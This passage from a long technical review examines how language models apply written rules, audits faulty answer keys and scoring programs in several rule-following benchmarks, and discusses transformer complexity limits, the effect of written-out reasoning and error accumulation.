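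Xiao and Cai found discrepancies in 20 of the 618 reference programs for SARA and immigration. One program was meant to grant Alice a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her father Bob. It counted Bob twice and left Alice out, which gives the same $4,000 total. Dou and colleagues had kept a program only if its final answer matched the label. That check can't detect two errors that cancel out, and a model that learns from such a program learns the wrong rule.

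### The missing zero in RuleArena's tax answers

Xiao and Cai traced answers back to the rules they came from, reran the reference programs and tested the scoring programs with answers of their own. After correcting a fault, they also rescored responses that models had already given, so any change in the score comes from the correction.

One fault concerns a line on the US income tax form. A taxpayer subtracts credits from the tax, and the instructions add, "If zero or less, enter -0-." Credits of this kind can reduce the tax to nothing but can't turn it into a refund. RuleArena's program for computing the answers left that limit out. In one case it worked like this:

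| Step | RuleArena's answer key | Following the form |
|---|---|---|
| Tax before credits | $7,102 | $7,102 |
| Minus credits of $8,192 | −$1,090 | $0 |
| Plus other taxes, minus payments ($703 in all) | −$387 | $703 |
| Result | A refund of $387 | $703 owed |

RuleArena's own program overlooked an exception in this case, so a model that followed the instructions was marked wrong. The test is meant to find this same mistake in models. A second program in RuleArena, which checks individual rules, did apply the limit.

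Restoring the limit changed 27 of the 300 tax answers, including 13 for the 100 hardest problems. Xiao and Cai then rescored the responses from Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which had used very high reasoning effort, and from Gemma 4 31B, which had used high effort.

| Model | Correct by the original key | Correct by the revised key |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 209 of 300 | 224 of 300 |
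| GPT-6 Luna | 241 of 300 | 261 of 300 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 of 300 | 220 of 300 |

Under the new key, 61 answers previously marked wrong counted as correct, and in 48 of these the model had explicitly applied the limit. Haiku also lost one case, where a different mistake had led it to the old key's faulty answer. Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 cases to 4.

Even with the revised key, the scoring is not reliable for every case. All 300 answers in the key assume that one input missing from the prompt is zero. The program that reads the responses takes the first amount described as owed or overpaid, which isn't always the final one. Haiku correctly ended one response with an overpayment of $16,387 but got no credit because it had mentioned earlier that the total tax owed was $0.

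A model can also reach the right answer despite an error. Gemma added five credits and got $8,841 instead of $7,841. Both sums exceed the tax, so the limit makes the result zero in either case.

The scores are far higher than those of Nair and colleagues, who tested four open-weight models on the same tax problems in August 2026. None of their models got more than 10% right without a solver, while Gemma got 65% on the same faulty answer key. Their models' replies averaged fewer than 30 tokens, which is enough to state a result but not to fill in a tax return. The models also differ, so reply length may not explain the whole gap, but a low score from such short replies is weak evidence of whether a model can apply tax rules.

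### The missing decimal point in LegalBench

LegalBench is a large collection of legal tasks that includes SARA's tax amounts, 96 of them for testing. Its scoring program accepts an answer within about 10% of the correct amount. If p is the model's answer and r is the correct one, the answer passes when

|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1

Before this calculation, the program deletes commas and decimal points. In one case the correct tax is $259,487, and Gemma answered $259,487.13. Without the decimal point, that becomes 25,948,713, about 100 times too large, so the answer failed. The same fault would pass an answer of $2,594.87, which is about 100 times too small, because it becomes 259,487.

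The formula also fails when the correct tax is zero. It then accepts only values between 0.09 and 0.11, but the program can read only whole numbers, so no answer, not even zero, could pass in the four cases where no tax is owed.

| Model | Original scoring | Decimal point kept | Exact zero also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 of 96 | 87 of 96 | 91 of 96 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 of 96 | 83 of 96 | 87 of 96 |
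| Gemma 4 31B | 8 of 96 | 84 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

Keeping the decimal point raised acceptance of the same model answers by 77 to 82 percentage points. With the second correction, the gain on those answers exceeded 80 points for all three models, and Haiku moved from a tie for last place to first.

The fault penalizes models that include cents in their answers. An older model that rounded to whole dollars would have lost points only on the four zero cases, so it would be wrong to add 80 points to published LegalBench scores. Xiao and Cai did not check how the fault affected earlier studies.

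The corrected scores accept answers within 10% of the correct tax, so the models may have calculated fewer than 87 to 91 taxes exactly. In Gemma's case, an answer of $240,000 would also pass. DeonticBench's SARA scores are much lower, partly because it allowed a difference of only $1, selected hard cases and tested older models.

### Solved steps with the wrong amounts

Some OpenExempt prompts include the answers to earlier steps and ask the model to finish. Servantez and colleagues found that this usually improved performance but sometimes hurt it. GPT-5's F1 score for finding the smallest unprotected total fell from 0.65 to 0.56 when the prompt included the maximum amount for each exemption. They suggest that reasoning models are trained to work through a problem from the start, so a partial solution disrupts them.

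But some of the supplied amounts contradict the final answers. Each spouse in a married couple may be able to claim certain exemptions once. The program that computes the maximum amounts applies each exemption only once, while the program for the final plan can apply it again. For one couple's $8,200 car, the prompt gave a maximum of $4,450, but the official plan protected all $8,200. Xiao and Cai found such contradictions in 33 of the 100 records in one part of the test. They did not determine which amount is legally correct.

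They then used 69 of these records in an experiment. They specified that both spouses used the federal exemptions and owned everything equally, and asked each model for the smallest total that must stay unprotected. Each model answered once with the original amounts, once with corrected amounts and once with no amounts.

| Model | Original amounts | Corrected amounts | No amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
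| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50 of 69 | 68 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 66 of 69 | 68 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 of 69 | 64 of 69 | 69 of 69 |

In one case, including the exemption amount in the prompt led Haiku to a wrong answer. A couple had a $54,990 car, a vehicle exemption of $4,450 each and a further allowance of $30,850. Haiku took the supplied $4,450 as the limit for both spouses together and answered that $19,690 of the car's value was unprotected. When the prompt omitted the $4,450 figure, Haiku used $8,900 and correctly answered $15,240.

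Faulty amounts can't fully explain Servantez and colleagues' results, though, because GPT-5's score also fell, to 0.59, when the prompt listed only the exemptions that apply to each belonging, with no amounts. Gemma's three new errors with the corrected amounts suggest that a supplied step can distract a model even when the step is correct, but three cases are too few to establish this.

### Workplace policies for moderators and assistants

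Company policies are often shorter than tax law, and models can do very well on them. Nair and colleagues gave four open-weight models an HR policy and 300 descriptions of workplace situations to classify as safe or unsafe. The models got 95% or 96% right, and even one with 8 billion parameters reached 96%. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in six ways, for example by adding distractions or an angry tone, accuracy stayed at 93% or above.

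The HR policy consists of simple rules, such as a ban on working under the influence of alcohol, and the prompts averaged fewer than 500 tokens. Leading models did far worse on SafePyramid's longer policies with exceptions, although in that test they must identify every violated rule, not just give a verdict. The results on the HR policy therefore don't show that a model can handle a long guideline document.

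*PolicyGuardBench* covers a similar task for AI agents. Each record contains a policy and a summary of what an agent did on a website, and the task is to decide whether the agent violated the policy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of records with identical prompts but conflicting labels. One policy required the agent to get the user's confirmation before clicking a certain link when the risk was high. Two records list the same 18 actions under that policy, but one is labeled "violation" and the other "no violation". The summaries may have left out a detail that explains the different labels, or one label may be wrong.

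This fault has little effect on scores. In the newer version's test set, a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt must get at least 61 of the 11,545 records wrong, or about 0.5%. Prompts that occur only once may also have wrong labels, which this method can't detect.

Scoring programs for office tasks were sometimes too lenient. In a task from *TheAgentCompany*, three departments each have $10,000 for equipment, and an agent must tell each manager the total cost of the requests and whether the budget is sufficient. The scoring program checks only the totals. Xiao and Cai got full marks for replies with the right totals but every budget judgment reversed. An agent could tell a manager that $11,917 of equipment fits a $10,000 budget and still pass. In *WorkArena++*, a company manual allows at most one hour between certain scheduled requests, but the scoring program allows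 24 hours.

Xiao and Cai wrote these replies and schedules themselves, so nobody knows how often real agents have benefited. They did use real responses to measure one fault that inflates scores. The scoring program for *ConditionalQA*, a set of questions about policy documents, leaves out any question for which it has no readable answer. Gemma gave no readable answer to 53 of 285 questions. It scored 58.0% when these were left out and 47.2% when they were counted as wrong.

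The same test's answer key is wrong on a question with an exclusion. The question asks who can accompany an employee to a meeting *other than* a colleague or a union representative, but the key lists both among the correct answers.

### Weaknesses that survive the corrections

Xiao and Cai established that particular faults exist, but their findings don't provide an error rate. They chose tests with accessible code and often examined only selected cases. They used language models to help compare the answers with the rules, and no legal or tax experts reviewed the findings. The 27 wrong tax answers include every error caused by one missing limit, but the same answers may contain other faults. Their rescoring used only one response per case from each of three models, so the models' ranking could change in another run.

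The poor tax results of 2024 still hold after the correction. GPT-4o scored zero on the 100 hardest problems, and because 13 of the answers to those problems changed, its score could rise to 13% at most. The finding that models of that time tended to overlook conditional rules also holds, at least for the baggage problems, which the incomplete list of basketball rules did not affect.

Newer models do much better on both sets of tax problems, even though the three tested are not their developers' strongest. With the revised RuleArena key, GPT-6 Luna got 87% of the tax returns right, and the three models each got between 39 and 80 wrong. Some of those errors are due to the missing input or to the program that reads the answers. None of the models missed more than 9 of the 96 SARA amounts in LegalBench.

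In OpenExempt, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had real difficulty dividing allowances among several belongings, but three models from late 2026 solved every case in Xiao and Cai's simplified version. That version removed the choice of jurisdiction, so it did not test the drop in performance with four past homes, and the answer key for those cases still needs to be checked.

The drop caused by irrelevant facts is the most worrying result that the audit did not overturn. On the final task, it affected every model tested, including the best ones, and real case files are full of details like the nephew's savings account. However, the scores are from 2025 models, and Xiao and Cai's experiment did not add irrelevant facts.

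## What a model can compute with and without written-out reasoning

In several of the tests so far, the same model scored far higher when it could reason before answering. One explanation comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. This explanation concerns what a network's design allows it to compute, however well its developers train it.

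### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and pass these lists through a fixed number of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes a token's list from what the layer below produced for that token and the ones before it. A longer prompt gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. A transformer with 40 layers can therefore do only about 40 rounds of work, each building on the last, before it produces its first output token.

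Theorists model a single pass through a transformer as a Boolean circuit, a network of gates such as AND, OR and NOT, whose depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n² or n³, in the input length n. Gates in these circuits can read any number of inputs and take a majority vote among them, which allows counting. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers without writing out its reasoning can solve only problems in TC0, and they build on this result in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

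General chains of if-then rules are probably outside this class. Take the rules "if X1 and X2, then X3" and "if X3 and X4, then X5". Applying the second may require the result of the first, and a longer set of rules can require more such rounds than any fixed number of layers provides. Deciding what follows from rules like these is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and a problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it in a simple way. A fixed-depth circuit that could chain any set of rules could therefore solve every problem in P.

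Most theorists consider that very unlikely, but nobody has proved it impossible. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that settled a famous related question about circuits that add and multiply. According to theorist Lance Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional classes.

### What written steps add

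A model makes a full pass through its layers for each token it writes, so the text can carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much computational power this adds, depending on how the number of written steps grows with the input length n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most problems that need very little memory, which probably excludes chaining rules |
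| About n | Among other things, any process with a fixed number of states, such as tracking an order through a list of events |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, including chaining rules |

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, so the theory gives no reason to expect much from a sentence or two of reasoning on a problem that needs a long chain. More generally, if t is the number of written steps and CoT(t) is the class of problems that some transformer can solve with about that many, then

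TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where TIME(t) is what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps, and the right-hand side leaves out logarithmic factors.

The left half of this result assumes an idealized transformer whose attention spreads evenly over the tokens it selects and ignores the rest, and whose normalization step is slightly more general than in real models. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a similar result for models with fixed numerical precision in its review of related work, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on one set of assumptions.

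### From chains of rules to full default logic

Exceptions make reasoning harder than chaining ordinary rules mainly when the rules depend on each other in a circle through `not`.

| Task | Difficulty | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a small fixed formula when every fact is known | Within TC0 | A fixed number of layers is enough |
| Chain rules without negation | P-complete | Fast for a computer, but probably too deep for a single pass |
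| Chain rules with `not` but no circles through it | P-complete | The same |
| Decide whether a program with circles through `not` has an answer set | NP-complete | A guess is quick to check, but a correct one may be hard to find |
| Decide whether a set of defaults in Reiter's full logic has an extension | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP | Even checking a guess can be hard |

The refund program has no such circle. A solver can first settle the facts (opened, defective, clearance), then `blocked`, then `refundable`, so every `not` refers to something it has already worked out. Logicians call such a program stratified, and *Data Conflict Resolution Using Trust Mappings* (2010) notes that it always has exactly one answer set. The rules "refund unless replaced" and "replace unless refunded" can't be ordered this way because each depends on the other's result. Two insurance policies create the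 same circle if each covers a loss only when the other does not.

Ranking the rules can keep computation low even when they conflict. In *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, Maher proved that in defeasible logic, a system with default rules and explicit priorities, the time needed to draw every conclusion grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. In one of his examples, a platypus is a monotreme and has fur, which suggests a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, which suggests the opposite. The monotreme rule outranks the egg rule and the fur rule outranks the bill rule, so every opposing rule is overridden and the platypus counts as a mammal. If two conflicting rules have no ranking, neither applies. Default logic would instead produce two extensions, or alternative sets of conclusions, and a reasoner may have to search through many such combinations.

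That search makes the answer-set problem NP-complete. Reiter's full logic is harder because a default's justification can be any logical formula, and testing whether formulas are consistent with each other is itself NP-complete. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) credits the exact classification of its complexity to Gottlob and Stillman, who found it independently in 1992. In *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic*, Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues (2008) restricted which logical connectives the formulas may contain. As the restrictions tightened, the complexity fell to NP, then to P, and in some cases the problem became trivial.

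Written-out reasoning probably can't solve every case of these harder problems. With a polynomial number of written steps, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, so it could always decide whether an answer set exists only if P equals NP. That question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). But OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis in October showed that the worst cases are not quite as hard as many theorists had assumed. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the new method's running time on a standard NP-complete problem grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any fixed c above zero, but still faster than any polynomial.

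These results all concern the hardest cases as problems grow without limit. Fortnow points out that even if P and NP differ, solvers and neural networks may work well on the cases people care about. A policy with one circular dependency, between refunds and replacements, has only four guesses to check.

### A short exception chain is a shallow formula

The refund formula from the first section needs three layers of gates when every fact is known:

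within 30 days ∧ (¬opened ∨ defective) ∧ ¬clearance

One layer negates "opened" and "clearance", the next computes "not opened or defective", and the last combines everything with AND. The flight-readiness formula for the spacecraft statute, A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D, also needs three layers. A network with dozens of layers has more than enough for either formula.

A much longer chain of exceptions doesn't need a deeper circuit. If a rule has exceptions E1, E2, E3 and so on, each of which cancels the one before it, the outcome depends on how many hold in a row, starting with E1, before the first that doesn't. The rule applies if that count is even. For a recent purchase that is opened and defective, the count is two, so the customer gets a refund. If the item is opened but works, the count is one and there is no refund. With ten exceptions, a circuit can test every possible count at the same time,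 using one AND gate for each, and combine the even counts in a single OR gate.

The limits on a single pass therefore can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 misjudged seven of the 68 spacecraft cases. A model also has to work out from the English what each "unless" modifies, a step the formula leaves out, but with four short provisions this takes little computation too. Some network of the same design could do all of this in one pass, but training may not have produced that network.

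Depth matters when the facts are not given. If one rule determines whether a dent is a defect, another defines a dent, and a third depends on where the kettle was made, the model has to apply these rules in order before it can use the refund formula. But most tests with realistic rules have short chains. In RuleWeaver, average scores fell by more than half when the depth rose from two steps to four. A large model has far more than four layers, so the theoretical limit is unlikely to have caused that drop, although finding each rule among 200 also takes some layers.

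### Tracking rotations without writing them down

The number of steps a model can compute in one pass depends on its training as well as its number of layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a task in which each step depends on the one before. The model has to name which of 60 possible orientations an object ends up in after a series of rotations. Guessing is right 1.7% of the time, and theory predicts that no single pass can do better than that on a long enough series.

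Small transformers trained to write down the orientation after every rotation were always right, even with 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy dropped to chance. Other small transformers learned to do the task without writing anything. They could track about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight.

The same researchers described the task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When it could finish its reasoning, Qwen3-32B named the right orientation 62% of the time after 4 rotations and 29% after 8. With no reasoning, or with filler in its place, no model exceeded 3% at any length. The researchers present this as agreement with their theory, but 4 rotations are too few to test it, since a two-layer network can learn to track 8. Without reasoning, the models did just as badly on a version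 of the task that a single pass can solve by counting, so they had apparently never learned to do either version without writing out the steps.

Written-out reasoning also fell well short of what the theory allows. On series of more than 8 rotations, no Qwen3 model was right more than 7.5% of the time, even with its full reasoning, while the small specialized networks scored perfectly on series many times longer.

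On mathematics problems, removing the reasoning lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its tokens did as much damage as removing it. He and colleagues also cut the reasoning short. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B got 13% right with the first quarter of its reasoning and 60% with the first three quarters. The answer already appeared in the part they kept for 16% and 68% of the problems, only slightly more than the model got right.

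So the models did much of their computation in the written reasoning. But a model trained to write thousands of tokens before answering has had little training in answering without them. The drop in performance without written reasoning measures how much that model relies on it, and another model of the same size might compute more in a single pass.

### Reasoning modes on rule tasks

Comparisons within one model are the most useful for rules because the model's size and most of its training stay the same. The table combines results from earlier sections with new ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Ren and colleagues tested with its thinking mode on and off.

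| Task | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules with 20 irrelevant ones added | GPT-5.4 | 54.7% | 96.4% |
| Coding instructions with numbered priorities | GPT-5.4 | 15.5% | 60.9% |
| Choosing which version of a law applies | GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 23.7% |
| Producing an answer set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.5% | 24.4% |
| Judging one statement (F1) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.97 |
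| Checking a proposed answer set (F1) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Written-out reasoning helps most on tasks where a model has to keep track of many intermediate results. It can also help with exceptions. In the DeReLab conversations, reasoning mode nearly closed Qwen3-32B's gap between supporting and defeating facts. But Gemini hardly improved at checking an answer set, although checking one, much like producing one, requires deriving everything that follows from the reduced rules. The theoretical difficulty of a task is therefore only a rough guide to how much reasoning will help.

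"Reasoning off" also means different things in different studies. Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked for only a "yes" or "no", whereas Ren and colleagues did not restrict the answer format, so Gemini could write out steps in its visible reply. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that some models keep reasoning even when told to answer directly. Counting replies that contain reasoning as "reasoning off" would make the benefit of reasoning look smaller than it is.

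Some comparisons showed little or no benefit, but GPT-5.4 already had a near-perfect score on the 20 difficult insurance cases, and DeonticBench's comparison of effort levels was small.

### Tasks where reasoning lowered accuracy

The clearest cases of written-out reasoning hurting performance come from older models that were asked to think step by step. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate. In one, a model had to learn labels for items from examples. A general pattern predicted most labels, but some items were exceptions. Models learned the labels more slowly when they used chain of thought.

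This result is less relevant to policies than it may seem, because nobody told the model the rule or the exceptions. It could succeed by memorizing each item's label, and a model that writes out a general pattern may apply it to items that don't fit. A refund policy states its exceptions, and a model can keep track of them by writing them down.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken found an average loss of 11 points among the better models. This result is more relevant here because the arguments in their test did state the default rules. But most of those arguments took only one or two steps, so intermediate results could help little, and there was more room to object that a default conclusion was not certain.

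Both studies used prompts to get the models to write out their reasoning. Developers trained the models in the table to reason, usually by rewarding reasoning that ends in correct answers. These models are also newer, and their tasks were longer. Any of these differences could explain the change from losses to gains, and no study here varies them one at a time.

Written-out reasoning can lower accuracy even in a model trained to reason, as it did when the smaller Qwen3 model chose between versions of a law. Length can itself be a problem. The same survey of reasoning models reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then falls, though this could also happen because harder problems lead to longer reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (2026) has stronger evidence that length can cause errors, because limiting the number of reasoning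 tokens reduced some of the errors on questions about what other people believe or intend. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but hurt on trick questions about the scope of a phrase, where the first answer was sometimes right. Neither test uses written rules, but misjudging what a phrase applies to is also a common way to misread an "unless".

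The best length for written-out reasoning seems to depend on the model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews research in which the best length fell as models became more capable, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models did better on answer sets with shorter outputs. An effort setting that works well for one model may therefore work poorly for its successor.

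## Learned shortcuts, prior knowledge and accumulating errors

Limits on what a model can compute in one pass don't explain why models misjudge short exception chains. Models may also overlook exceptions, make small errors that accumulate over many rules, or follow habits from training instead of the rules in the prompt. These explanations predict different mistakes, so test results can help distinguish them.

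### A missing exception leaves no gap

In a policy made of strict rules, overlooking a rule can make the reader miss a conclusion but can't lead to a false one, because strict rules are monotonic. Exceptions remove this guarantee. Suppose the clerk's copy of the refund policy lacks one of its four rules, and a customer returns a week-old kettle that is opened and defective.

| Missing rule | From the clearance shelf (correct answer: no) | From the ordinary shelf (correct answer: yes) |
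|---|---|---|
| 30-day rule | no | **no** |
| Opened-item rule | no | yes |
| Defect rule | no | **no** |
| Clearance rule | **yes** | yes |

The wrong answers are in bold. When the clearance rule is missing, a refund looks justified because the purchase is recent and the defect lifts the bar on opened items. Nothing in the other three rules suggests that a fourth exists. To be sure of a "yes", the clerk has to check every rule in the handbook for one that cancels it. With strict rules, only answers such as "no rule allows this" require such a search.

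Overlooking a rule causes an error only if that rule would have changed the outcome. A reader with a 98% chance of noticing each rule has only a 36% chance of noticing all the rules in a list of 50. But if the clearance rule is the only one that blocks this refund, the risk of wrongly granting it is still just 2%, because overlooking a gift-card rule doesn't affect the decision. A longer list increases the risk of error if it contains more exceptions that apply to the case, or if it makes each rule easier to miss.

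If models fail mainly because they overlook exceptions, their wrong answers should match what the rules would give with an applicable exception deleted. Most of these errors should also disappear when the prompt contains only the relevant rules.

The evidence is mixed. When Yuan and colleagues asked models only to identify the relevant rules and the links between them, the best score was 62.5 out of 100. In one cybersecurity task, models often found the general requirements but missed the controls for specific conditions. In a game task, they merged separate rules for different travel speeds. However, supplying the right rules raised scores on the full tasks only modestly, and RuleWeaver gave a similar result. Tests with irrelevant strict rules showed that long lists lower accuracy even without exceptions. None of these studies compares two lists of equal length, one with exceptions and one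 without, so none measures how much exceptions lower accuracy beyond the effect of length.

### When small errors multiply

The SafePyramid calculation assumed independent errors, so that a model with accuracy p on each rule gets n rules right with probability pⁿ. The same formula can be applied to RuleTrek, where the 11 models averaged 76.5 on tasks with at most 3 relevant rules. Treating this as 76.5% accuracy on exactly 3 rules gives

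p = 0.765^(1/3) ≈ 0.915

p¹⁴ ≈ 0.29

The actual average on tasks with at least 14 rules was 23.6, fairly close to the predicted 29. But the prediction depends heavily on its assumptions. RuleTrek also grades the reasoning behind correct answers, and if that reasoning earned an average grade of 90% in both groups, the predicted score would be 42. Each group also covers a range of rule counts. If the smaller tasks had 2 rules on average instead of 3, the prediction would be 15.

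The same value of p can be tried on each of RuleTrek's subject areas, using the average number of relevant rules.

| Field | Average number of rules | Predicted score | Actual average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 5.6 | 61 | 60 |
| Cybersecurity | 7.1 | 53 | 38 |
| Software policy | 7.7 | 50 | 50 |
| Procurement | 8.7 | 46 | 21 |
| Tax | 12.2 | 34 | 69 |
| PostgreSQL | 13.9 | 29 | 16 |

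The predictions were almost exactly right for games and software policy, but scores on the tax tasks were twice as high as predicted, and scores on the procurement tasks were less than half what was predicted. The difficulty of the individual rules evidently matters as much as their number.

Errors are not independent either. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, analyzed chains in which each step uses the result of the one before. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong, and c the chance that a step starting from a wrong value happens to produce the right one. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps is then

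sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

In the long run, accuracy settles at c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is much smaller than ε, so accuracy falls almost to zero. That assumption is reasonable for multiplication, where a wrong intermediate number rarely leads to the right product. On a yes-or-no question, a second mistake can easily cancel the first. If every mistake flips the answer, c equals ε, and with ε = 0.085 the accuracy after 14 steps is about 54% instead of 29%. A model can therefore get many refund decisions right despite faulty reasoning.

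Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Without written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but more than half of its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would take 69 turns.

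To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. Very large models without a reasoning mode showed the same effect, but Qwen3 models in reasoning mode did not.

Reasoning models could also do far more steps in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. Large models without written-out reasoning couldn't get past six. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 would need about 99.99% accuracy per step to achieve this result.

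By that standard, the 8.5% error rate per rule in the RuleTrek calculation is very high. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because looking up a number and adding it is much easier than applying a tax rule. Still, reasoning models can evidently carry out a long series of simple steps, and the formula doesn't explain why they so often get a single rule wrong. A proper test would first measure p on individual rules and then compare pⁿ with accuracy on whole policies. If accuracy fell much faster than pⁿ, the interaction between the rules would have to be part of the cause.

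### Counting rules instead of applying them

A model can also do well on a test without applying the rules, by relying on features that correlate with the right answer. Such a model should fail on problems from a different source, even if they are no harder. If it had learned the rules of logic, the source would make no difference.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this with BERT, an early language model, in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Each problem listed facts and strict rules about a person, such as "if smart and cautious, sad", and asked whether a given statement followed. The researchers first set BERT's weights by hand to show that it was large enough for the task. This version solved every problem that needed 10 steps or fewer.

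They then trained BERT in the usual way, on problems from two generators. One picked rules at random and worked out which statements followed. The other first decided which statements should be true and then picked rules to match. The table gives accuracy on problems that took six steps, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Problems used for training | Tested on the first generator | Tested on the second generator |
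|---|---|---|
| First generator | 95.5% | 57.3% |
| Second generator | 69.2% | 99.0% |

Models trained on both kinds of problem scored well on both, but their accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly modified the second generator. They had not learned a general method, although the hand-set weights prove that they could implement one.

The number of rules is one clue to the answer. Adding strict rules can only add conclusions, so "true" is more often the answer for long lists than for short ones. In the first generator's problems, "true" became the more common answer once there were more than 40 rules. Zhang and colleagues argue that such patterns exist in almost any set of logic problems and are too numerous to remove. Exceptions would disrupt this pattern, because an added rule could then also cancel a conclusion. A model that has learned to associate many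 rules with "yes" might grant too many refunds under a long policy, but the study's problems had no exceptions, so it can't show whether this happens.

Dziri and colleagues found something similar with larger models and harder tasks. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, and it became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every step didn't help with the larger problems. The calculations needed for the problems it got right had appeared more often in the training data than those needed for the problems it got wrong, which suggests that it was recalling pieces of earlier solutions. In one set of multiplications, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after written steps that contained at least one error.

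This evidence is correlational because the researchers had no access to the models' internal activity. Both studies tested models now several generations old, and Sinha and colleagues' results for GPT-5 show that the failure on longer problems was not permanent. The tendency to answer "True" regardless of the rules, seen in two tests in earlier sections, is a simpler shortcut of the same kind.

### Programs in which "+" means minus

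Prior knowledge can interfere even when a model has learned a general method. A shop might refund opened items but refuse sealed ones, and a model that has seen thousands of ordinary policies might apply the usual rule instead. If this is a major cause of errors, models should do worse when familiar words have unfamiliar meanings than when the words are new, and their wrong answers should match the familiar rule.

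Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested the first of these predictions with PLSemanticsBench, which they first released in October 2025. The model is given a short program and a complete set of formal rules for running it, and has to give the final value of every variable. In one version, the rules swap the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" subtracts and "<" means "greater than". In another, the rules replace the familiar symbols with ones from a rare ancient script but keep their ordinary meanings. Both versions require the model to look up what each symbol does, but only the first conflicts with what it already knows.

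The table shows accuracy on 162 programs adapted by hand from coding exercises. The first two models wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to, and the other four are reasoning models.

| Model | No rules in the prompt | Ordinary meanings | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 65% | 27% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 77% | 48% | 2% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 86% | 7% |
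| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 100% | 98% |

The gap between the last two columns is the best behavioral evidence that prior knowledge can override explicit rules. Misunderstood notation probably didn't cause the gap, because most models matched the formal rules to English descriptions almost perfectly. The swap is needed because a perfect score with ordinary meanings doesn't show that a model followed the rules. GPT-5-mini got a perfect score with ordinary meanings, but it also ran every program correctly without any rules (first column).

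Asking Llama to write out its reasoning raised its accuracy from 25% to 77% with ordinary meanings, but with swapped meanings its accuracy fell from 5% to 2%. Training models to reason didn't reliably solve the problem either, since QwQ scored 7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, so not all models of its generation have this weakness.

Prior knowledge can't account for all of these results. When the researchers wrote the rules in a different formal notation, QwQ's accuracy with swapped meanings rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%, even though the conflict with familiar meanings was the same in both notations. On a set of much longer, computer-generated programs, Gemini's accuracy fell from 69% with ordinary meanings to 47% with new symbols and 39% with swapped meanings. Most of that drop appeared with the new symbols, which don't conflict with familiar meanings.

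### A soccer match in which misses count

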